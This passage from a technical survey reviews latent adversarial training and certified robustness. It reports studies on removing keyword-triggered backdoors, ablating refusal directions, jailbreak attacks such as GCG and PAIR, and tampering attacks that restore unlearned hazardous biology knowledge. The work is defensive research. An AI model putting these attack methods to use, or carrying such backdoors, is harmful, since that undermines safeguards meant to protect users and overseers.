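Targeted LAT had a clearer effect on backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that helped with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword. They retrained each model on pairs of harmless and harmful replies, without using the keyword. A separate reward model then scored the safety of the replies when the keyword was present. For one keyword, the score was −6.95 originally, −1.27 after ordinary retraining and 2.78 after retraining with LAT. The other backdoors showed the same pattern.

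This is a better result than Casper and colleagues got for text generation, perhaps because Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the backdoors did and could direct the optimizer towards harmful replies even without the keyword. The general-knowledge score usually fell by less than one percentage point, although it fell by 2.3 points in one run that used an approximate keyword.

LAT did less to remove knowledge permanently. The researchers trained models to forget potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity material, then retrained them on two examples of it. This recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in those trained with it. An attacker who can retrain the model could still restore much of that knowledge.

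Other researchers have since applied LAT to different behaviors. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use it to stop a model from repeating private details in its input. The optimizer perturbs the activations to make disclosure more likely, and a penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original. The trained model might still paraphrase the details, so a second model checks every reply and a third rewrites those that leak. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies LAT to statements about personality, and its optimizer pushes the model to agree with undesirable ones.

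### Layers, token positions and budget

LAT is sensitive to which layers the optimizer perturbs and how strongly. Casper and colleagues got their best results in early transformer layers (layer 3 of 24 in one model and layer 4 of 32 in another). Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spaced roughly evenly through the model. The perturbation at each layer can have length up to ε, so the four taken together as one vector can have length up to 2ε.

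The training perturbs activations only at the prompt's tokens. The optimizer computes the perturbation δ with the harmful reply following the prompt, but the model trains with the refusal there instead. Since the two replies have different tokens at the same position, a perturbation computed there for one would make little sense for the other. Because the reply's activations aren't perturbed, the training doesn't cover steering that adds a vector at every token the model generates.

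Choosing the budget is harder. Casper and colleagues write that a perturbation's size is difficult to interpret or select in a principled way, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values. A budget that is too large can prevent the model from learning. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' methods for removing knowledge, an optimizer that could perturb an early layer too much stopped the model from forgetting anything.

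Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, show how much LAT's results can vary between models. They used LAT as a baseline for their own defence, with 16 gradient steps per perturbation, a budget of 6 and 500 training steps. They perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of replies to 12 kinds of jailbreak, and all scores are out of 100.

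| Model | Safety, before → after | Follows instructions | Fluency | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

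Llama became almost perfectly safe by this measure but lost most of its fluency and ability to follow instructions. Qwen kept most of both, but its safety improved less. One possible reason is that activation lengths vary so much between models that a budget of 6 is a large perturbation in one and a small one in another. Tuning the budget for each model might have given better trade-offs, so the table shows the risk of reusing the same settings across models rather than the best results LAT can achieve.

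Assogba and colleagues propose a steering defence that adds a fixed vector to the activations. The operator can adjust the vector's strength after deployment, whereas LAT fixes the trade-off between safety and ability during training. When the steering defence was allowed to lower a model's score by no more than 10 points on any measure of ability, LAT achieved higher safety on all four models, but it had used about twice as much training data.

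A developer must repeat the training for each budget they want to try. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient form of LAT that updates fewer parameters and simplifies the search for perturbations.

### Effects on how a model represents refusal

LAT can also change how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one with embedding-space training, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They computed each model's refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then sent each model 520 harmful requests while removing the component along that direction from its activations at every layer and token.

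| Model | Requests refused after removing its own refusal direction (95% interval) | Variation explained by the top two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% (16.9–23.9%) | 54% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% (33.9–42.3%) | 49% |
| LAT | 16.9% (13.7–20.1%) | 74% |

The last column describes how the activation differences between harmful and harmless requests are distributed. After LAT, more of the variation lay along two directions, so removing a single direction may have removed more of what the model uses to refuse. The refusal direction from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking the other two models.

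Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable than the original to an attack based on its own activations. The difference is only 3.5 percentage points and the intervals overlap, so it could be due to chance. The advantage of embedding-space training over LAT is much clearer. The evidence comes from only one attack on one model, but it shows that training against perturbations at layer 4 doesn't necessarily protect a model against a different perturbation applied throughout the network.

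### Training with random perturbations

Gu and colleagues, whose random perturbations made many models answer requests they would otherwise refuse, also tried to train models to resist such perturbations. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, starts with cases in which a random perturbation at a particular layer produced a harmful reply. It again adds a random perturbation at that layer, rather than using an optimizer to search for δ, and trains the model to give its original safe reply. After 20 training steps, they blend the new weights with the old ones so that accuracy on a common-sense test falls by no more than about five percentage points.

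| Model | Attack success at the worst layer, before → after | School maths problems solved | Common-sense questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

The training changed which layer was weakest, for example from layer 17 to layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The improvement in that model was small, and the test perturbations were random, like those in training. When Gu and colleagues used gradients to attack the original model, the success rate at its worst layer was twice as high as with random perturbations. A model trained to resist random perturbations may therefore still be quite vulnerable to gradient-based attacks.

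### Training for different wordings

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) adapted LAT to address the problem that models often answer a question worse when a user words it differently. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the wording that gave the worst answer tended to produce activations further from those of the original question. The correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was modest, at 0.36.

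Standard LAT limits the length of δ and searches for the largest loss, whereas Fu and Barez limit the change in the loss and search for the longest δ. They treat this δ as a rewording that keeps the question's meaning. To enforce the limit, they add a penalty whose weight grows until the limit holds, rather than shrinking δ when it breaks the limit. They then train the model to give the right answer with that perturbation in place.

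The test had 100 questions, each with ten rewordings, and compared every answer with GPT-4's. On Llama-3-8B, the win rate for the worst wording was 1.4% with ordinary training, 2.0% with standard LAT and 2.0% with the new method. For the original wording, it fell from 15.1% with ordinary training to 11.0% with standard LAT and 12.6% with the new method. On Mistral-7B, the new method raised the win rate from 0.01% to 1.6% for the worst wording and from 7.9% to 11.1% for the original. With only 100 questions, gains of one or two percentage points at such low win rates are weak evidence. Standard LAT also cut Llama-3's accuracy on an easy science test from 80.3% to 62.8%, while accuracy with the new method was 81.0%.

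### Why LAT gives no guarantee

The objective of LAT contains a true maximum over all perturbations within the budget, but step 2 only searches for it. If the search finds δ̂, then

ℓ(g(h(x) + δ̂), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y)

Training lowers the left-hand side, but the right-hand side, which a certificate has to bound, may stay high. The loss can fall because the model has become more robust or because the search has become worse at finding failures.

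Plateaus could cause this problem. The response curve used earlier, R(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 1))), has a slope of only 0.00045 at s = 0. An optimizer that starts there and takes 16 steps, each equal to the slope, moves less than 0.01 and finds almost no damage, even though the worst value within a budget of 1.5 is 0.99. Fixed-length steps or several random starting points would solve the problem here, but neither guarantees success in a space with thousands of dimensions.

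Gradient-based attacks can succeed less often than random perturbations. Gu and colleagues' gradient attack takes a single step, using only the sign of each entry of the gradient. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 64% of requests at the worst layer, while random perturbations succeeded on 69%. Testing with only the gradient attack would therefore have underestimated the model's vulnerability.

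A certified version of LAT would replace the search with a proven upper bound on the loss. For a linear head, the lowest score within the budget is s − ε‖w‖, so training can minimize ln(1 + e^(−(s − ε‖w‖))) directly. For a deeper network, bound propagation can give a proven lower bound on the score. Training on such a bound would push the model towards weights for which the proof succeeds, but if the bound is loose, it could also reduce accuracy just to prove robustness the model already has.

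This drawback could be severe for transformers, because the bounds would have to hold through attention and normalization in every layer after the perturbation. Transformers have already lost much of their accuracy when their Lipschitz bound was kept small. A developer could instead train those later layers on noisy activations and certify the model averaged over that noise, but this would give up LAT's advantage of running the trained model only once for each answer.

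The bound would also have to cover everything the optimizer may perturb, such as four layers and all the prompt's tokens at once. A low bound on the training examples would prove nothing about new prompts, so the operator would have to compute a certificate for each one.

For a chatbot, a bound on the loss could provide a useful guarantee. If −ln P(c) stays below 0.69 for every allowed perturbation, the model gives the refusal c, word for word, with a probability of at least one half. This covers the whole reply, not just its first token. A bound on the term for harmful replies would be less useful, because it would limit the probability of one harmful text but not of its other wordings.

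## Whether robustness at an inner layer predicts robustness to inputs

Developers who make a model robust to latent perturbations usually hope it will also withstand adversarial images or prompts. They could be relying on any of three claims: that a latent certificate implies robustness to inputs, that models which withstand latent attacks also tend to withstand input attacks, or that training against latent perturbations improves robustness to inputs. Logic can settle the first claim, but the other two need experiments.

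### When a latent certificate covers inputs

Suppose a certificate shows that the back part g keeps its answer for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. Suppose also that every input x′ in some allowed set produces activations within ρ of h(x). For any such x′, let δ = h(x′) − h(x). Then

f(x′) = g(h(x′)) = g(h(x) + δ)

and δ is within the budget, so the model gives x′ the same answer as x. The latent certificate therefore covers the whole allowed set. If h has Lipschitz constant L around x, the set includes every input within a distance of ρ/L.

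In a transformer, h(x) has to include the activations at every token position. A certificate for only the last token's activations is usually not enough, because changing an earlier word also changes the activations at that word's position, and attention in later layers uses those activations.

Without the condition on h, the implication fails. Let h(x) = 100x, and let g classify the activation a by the sign of a − 50. At x = 1 the activation is 100, so the latent radius is 50. But the model's output changes at x = 0.5, so the input radius is 0.5. The radii differ because h multiplies any change in the input by 100.

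Measuring both radii as percentages removes the discrepancy here, since both are 50%, but it doesn't always help. With h(x) = 1000x − 900, the activation at x = 1 is still 100 and the latent radius is still 50, or 50%. The answer now changes at x = 0.95, a change of only 5% in the input.

Robustness to inputs doesn't imply latent robustness either. Let h(x) = (x, 0), and let g classify the activations (a₁, a₂) by the sign of a₁ + 100a₂. At x = 1 the input radius is 1, because the class changes only when x reaches zero. The latent radius is 1/√10,001, or about 0.01, because a small decrease in a₂ flips the class. Every input gives a₂ = 0, so this weakness matters only if someone or some fault can change the activations directly.

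### Fragile inner layers in robust image classifiers

Real networks can resemble that last example. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) took image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to pixels and attacked each one at several inner layers. The classifiers made more mistakes under these attacks than under attacks on the image. Accuracy under attack generally fell with depth, then recovered somewhat in the last layers.

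The budget at each layer was proportional to how far adversarial images moved the activations there. This probably favours the latent attack, because the movement was measured by the single entry that changed most, but the attack could change every entry by that much. If an adversarial image moves one entry by 0.5 and the rest by 0.05, the latent attack can move all of them by 0.5. Some of the fragility may therefore come from the larger budget.

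Kumari and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could exploit these weak points by changing only the input. They looked for a latent perturbation that changed the answer, then for an image whose activations came close to the perturbed ones. On handwritten digits, this attack lowered accuracy to 90.8%, compared with 92.5% for a standard attack on the pixels. On two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), the two attacks were about equally strong. The inner weaknesses therefore gave little or no advantage to an attacker who could only change pixels.

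The same researchers then trained the classifiers for a few more rounds, perturbing both the image and one inner layer. The table shows accuracy under an attack on the pixels after this training and after two alternatives of the same length.

| Images | Training on perturbed images only | With random noise at an inner layer | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 47.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
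| House numbers | 54.6% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.5% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 93.8% | 93.6% | 94.2% |

Optimized latent perturbations helped on every dataset, whereas random noise made almost no difference on most of them. The LAT figures are for the best-performing layer in each case, so they probably overstate the method's benefit slightly. They are still good evidence that latent training can improve image classifiers' robustness to input perturbations, although a latent certificate alone guarantees nothing about inputs.

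### Why one changed token can leave the certified ball

A small ball around a prompt's embeddings may contain no other prompt, whereas a ball of any size around an image contains other images, because pixel values can change by arbitrarily small amounts (ignoring rounding).

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies properties of attention in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, such as which token an attention head weights most heavily. The guarantees hold when every entry of every token's embedding may change by up to 0.001 or 0.002. Replacing a token with its closest neighbour in the vocabulary changes at least one entry by 0.030 or more, and by 0.106 for the median token. The certified limits are thus 3–7% of the change made by the smallest possible token swap.

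*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), which studies an alternative to transformers that reads text into a fixed-size memory, reports an even smaller certified radius for a toy classifier. The radius is 0.0001 per entry, less than the average change caused by dropping one letter from a word.

The shape of the region is also wrong for text. The ball allows tiny changes at all positions, while a token swap makes one large change at one position. Enlarging the ball until it covers a swap would also let every other token change by the same amount, which makes the proof much harder. A better region would limit the number of changed positions and the size of each change separately, as for hardware faults. But this works only at the embedding step, because after the first attention layer, changing one token can also alter the activations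 at other positions.

If a new prompt moves the activation outside the certified ball, the certificate no longer applies, but the answer may not change. Janiak and colleagues found that prompts ending in "mist" and "dust" seemed to lie in the same stable region, although the distance between their activations is probably far larger than any radius a current certificate could cover.

Zhang and colleagues also certified attention over the region that five paraphrases of a sentence span in embedding space. With the small ball, two attention heads in BERT-tiny had looked equally stable on all three properties tested. Over the paraphrase region, they could certify one head's main target in 43–57% of cases and the other's in 0–57%, depending on the set of paraphrases. A region like this contains at least a few texts that a user might write, though another paraphrase could fall outside it.

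### Carrying a latent certificate back to images

For images, it is possible to start with a certificate at an inner layer and work back to the pixels. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, fine-tuned an image encoder so that its activations roughly follow a Gaussian mixture, with one cloud for each class. The classifier fits a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ and a frequency π to each class, and gives the activation vector a the score

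−(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) − log det Σ + 2 log π

It then picks the class with the highest score. This formula is simple enough to give an exact expression for a certified radius at the latent layer:

m / (c + √(c² + km))

Here m is the margin between the two highest scores, and c is half the steepest slope of the gap between the highest score and any other. The number k accounts for differences in shape between the clouds and is zero if they all have the same shape.

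For example, suppose two clouds on a line have centres at 0 and 4, equal frequencies and a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out the terms the classes share, an activation of 1 scores −1 for the nearer class and −9 for the other. Then m = 8, c = 4 and k = 0, so the radius is 1, which is the distance from the activation to the halfway point at 2. If the encoder can stretch distances up to tenfold, the certified radius for the image is 0.1.

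On CIFAR-10, the method classified 78.2% of pictures correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method listed. At a radius of 1, the figures were 40.5% and 39.5%. On ImageNet, the method reached 45.7% at a radius of 1. The best earlier method reached 67.0% by using an image generator to clean up noisy pictures, but it took 36 minutes per picture, compared with 2.7 minutes for the newer method.

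These radii depend on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate without proving a bound. They use CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest. An estimate that is too low would make the certificate false. Many of the earlier methods in the comparison use randomized smoothing, whose guarantees hold with a stated confidence and don't need such an estimate, so the accuracies are not strictly comparable.

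The latent radius follows from the classifier's formula, so it holds whether or not the activations form Gaussian clouds. The Gaussian assumption is needed to predict certified accuracy from the fitted mixture. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that accuracy on the real activations is lower than predicted by at most √(ε/2), where ε is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the real distribution differs from the mixture. This bound is 10 percentage points when ε = 0.02 and 100 points when ε = 2, which guarantees nothing. A divergence as small as 0.02 may be hard to confirm in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

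*Feature-Space Smoothing* also uses an inner representation to certify images. If a simple head makes the final choice, the method's bound on the features gives a certified radius for the chosen answer.

### Theory for embedding-space training

Language models have no comparable certificate, so researchers have tried to explain why training on perturbed embeddings should help against text attacks at all. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Its prompt contains N worked examples that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new case. During training, an adversary perturbs the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each. The expected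 error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, σ_min is the smallest of them, and O hides constant factors. A larger training budget ε makes the first part smaller. Fu and Wang conclude that robustness in embedding space provably improves robustness to inputs.

The simplest case shows how this happens. Suppose each example is a single number with a variance of 1, the embedding multiplies it by 1, and the prompt is long. Fu and Wang's solution then gives the prediction

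correct answer / (1 + ε²)

If the correct answer is 6, a model trained with ε = 1 predicts 3 and one trained with ε = 3 predicts 0.6. The effect of an attack on the examples shrinks by the same factors, 2 and 10. The model becomes more stable by relying less on its prompt, and with a very large ε it would answer 0 to everything. The bound therefore has a constant term that no choice of ε removes.

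The theorem also takes the embedding matrix as given. If training doubled both the embeddings and ε, the bound would stay the same. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error could rise while the bound falls. The theorem gives a plausible mechanism, but it does not provide a certified radius for any prompt.

Fu and Wang tested six real models against attacks that search for tokens (GCG) or have another model rewrite the request (PAIR). The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over an older reference model's.

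| Model | GCG success, before → after | PAIR success, before → after | Answers preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
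| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Embedding-space training clearly reduced the success of both attacks. It also made ordinary answers worse, drastically so for Mistral, which may explain part of the reduction, since a model that answers everything badly is harder to exploit. All six models were trained with ε = 0.05, so the table can't show whether a larger ε would have given more robustness, as the theory predicts.

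### What latent training leaves open

Latent adversarial training also improved robustness to attacks not used in training, as described earlier, but an average over attacks can hide the ones that still work. *MixAT* (2025) counts a harmful request as a failure if at least one of several attacks succeeds. By this measure, the original Zephyr-7B model failed on every request, and embedding-space training reduced the failure rate to between 67.5% and 70%.

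Two versions of LAT failed on 97.5% and 52.5% of requests. The version with fewer failures scored 22.9% on a four-option test of general knowledge, about what guessing would give, so its robustness is of little use. On Llama-3-8B, a published LAT model failed on 40% of requests, compared with 90% for the original model. A LAT model that the researchers trained themselves failed on 67.5%.

The paper's own method first rewrites each harmful request to be more persuasive, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. This cut Zephyr's failures to 15% and lowered its general-knowledge score by at most half a point. Training on rewritten requests alone left failures at 77.5%, and training on embedding perturbations alone left them at about 70%. The combination probably works better because a persuasive rewording moves the embeddings much further than the perturbation budget allows. Perturbing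 the reworded request lets the optimizer search near texts that an attacker might actually send.

### Correlations across models

A latent attack could still be a useful warning sign even if latent robustness guarantees nothing about inputs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence on this. The researchers used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget potentially dangerous biology, and saved eight checkpoints from each. Adding one published model gave them 65 models.

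They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed the prompt, and six tampered with the model itself: one perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed the activations at layer 5, one removed some of the weights, and three retrained the model briefly. An attack succeeded if it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

The latent attack was narrower than the attacks used to define a certificate. Che and colleagues optimized a single length-limited perturbation for all questions and applied it only at the tokens of a fixed introductory sentence. A model that withstands it could still fail under a perturbation designed for a particular question.

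The success of attacks on embeddings and on layer 5 correlated positively with the success of the prompt attacks. Three principal components explained 89% of the variation in attack success across models, where each component is a pattern in which several attacks become stronger or weaker together. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

Part of the pattern may simply reflect how much each model had forgotten. A checkpoint that has barely begun to forget has little lost knowledge to recover, so every attack will produce a small gain. One that has forgotten a lot leaves room for larger gains. Che and colleagues weighted the models by how well they had forgotten, which reduces this effect but may not remove it. They also note that the data points are not independent, since all 65 models are versions of one original and the eight checkpoints from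 each method are closely related, and they do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

Prompt attacks predicted one another better than tampering attacks predicted them. Their correlations with each other ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations with them. An evaluator who has already run some prompt attacks needs to know how much tampering attacks would add. Che and colleagues fitted linear models to predict the strongest prompt attack's success, testing each on models from a forgetting method left out of the fitting. With three attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised R², the share of variation explained, from 0.77 to 0.82. It did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success.

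Little of that gain seems to come from the latent attack. None of the five most accurate sets of three predictors includes the attack on layer 5. Three include brief retraining on biology texts, two include the embedding attack, and one includes retraining on unrelated text.

### Weaker results on held-out attacks and refusals

The correlations were weaker in a stricter test, which used an attack developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute and kept secret from most of the team. Results from removing weights and retraining on unrelated text still correlated with the attack's success, but the researchers do not report a similarly clear result for perturbed activations. When they switched to the institute's biology test and corrected for the models' general knowledge of the subject, most of the tampering attacks were only weakly predictive.

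The team repeated the study with nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Tampering success did correlate with the success of a secret attack from the company Haize Labs, carried out over several messages. Still, the evidence for a link is much weaker for refusals than for forgotten knowledge.

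In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested refusals in 33 open models. They attacked each model with up to 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a success if any prompt worked. They also checked how well faster tests predicted the result. One of these, an attack on the embeddings, took about five seconds per request, compared with about 29 minutes for the full set of prompts.

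Attacks on embeddings predicted the results of the full attack well, but so did sending each harmful request unchanged. Across six model families, the rank correlation with the full attack's ranking of the models was 0.94 for unchanged requests, 0.90 for perturbing the embeddings, and 0.79 for writing the start of the model's reply for it. Embedding attacks gave better rankings than unchanged requests only when the evaluators had fewer than about 50 requests.

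Since a test with no perturbation works this well, the correlation probably doesn't depend on the geometry of the activations. Some developers may just have trained their models to refuse more thoroughly, which would make them more robust to every attack. If so, a change that improves latent robustness alone might not improve robustness to prompts.

Che and colleagues' results include a small test of whether robustness at an inner layer predicts robustness to inputs. Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) to one of the unlearning methods hardly changed how much the best prompt attack recovered. The attack raised the biology score from 26% to 34% without LAT and from 32% to 39% with it. The comparison covers only one checkpoint per method, so it doesn't outweigh the gains from LAT in other settings.

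### Conservative estimates from changing the weights

That study also attacked the models by changing their weights rather than their activations. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of brief retraining recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. It recovered at least as much as the government institute's attack on 60 of the 65. An evaluator could therefore use retraining to get a cautious estimate of how much prompts might recover.

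In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) recommends this even for models whose weights stay private. Casper also says that latent adversarial training helped but did not solve the problem as hoped, and argues for making models resistant to tampering.

The estimate doesn't apply to latent perturbations. Retraining changes how the model processes every input at every layer, whereas a latent attack adds a vector of limited length at chosen points. The 64-of-65 result doesn't show that a model that withstands such a vector will also withstand prompt attacks. Even for retraining, the pattern is empirical. In six comparisons across the two tests, a prompt attack recovered more than retraining did, so treating the estimate as an upper bound would have been wrong in those cases.
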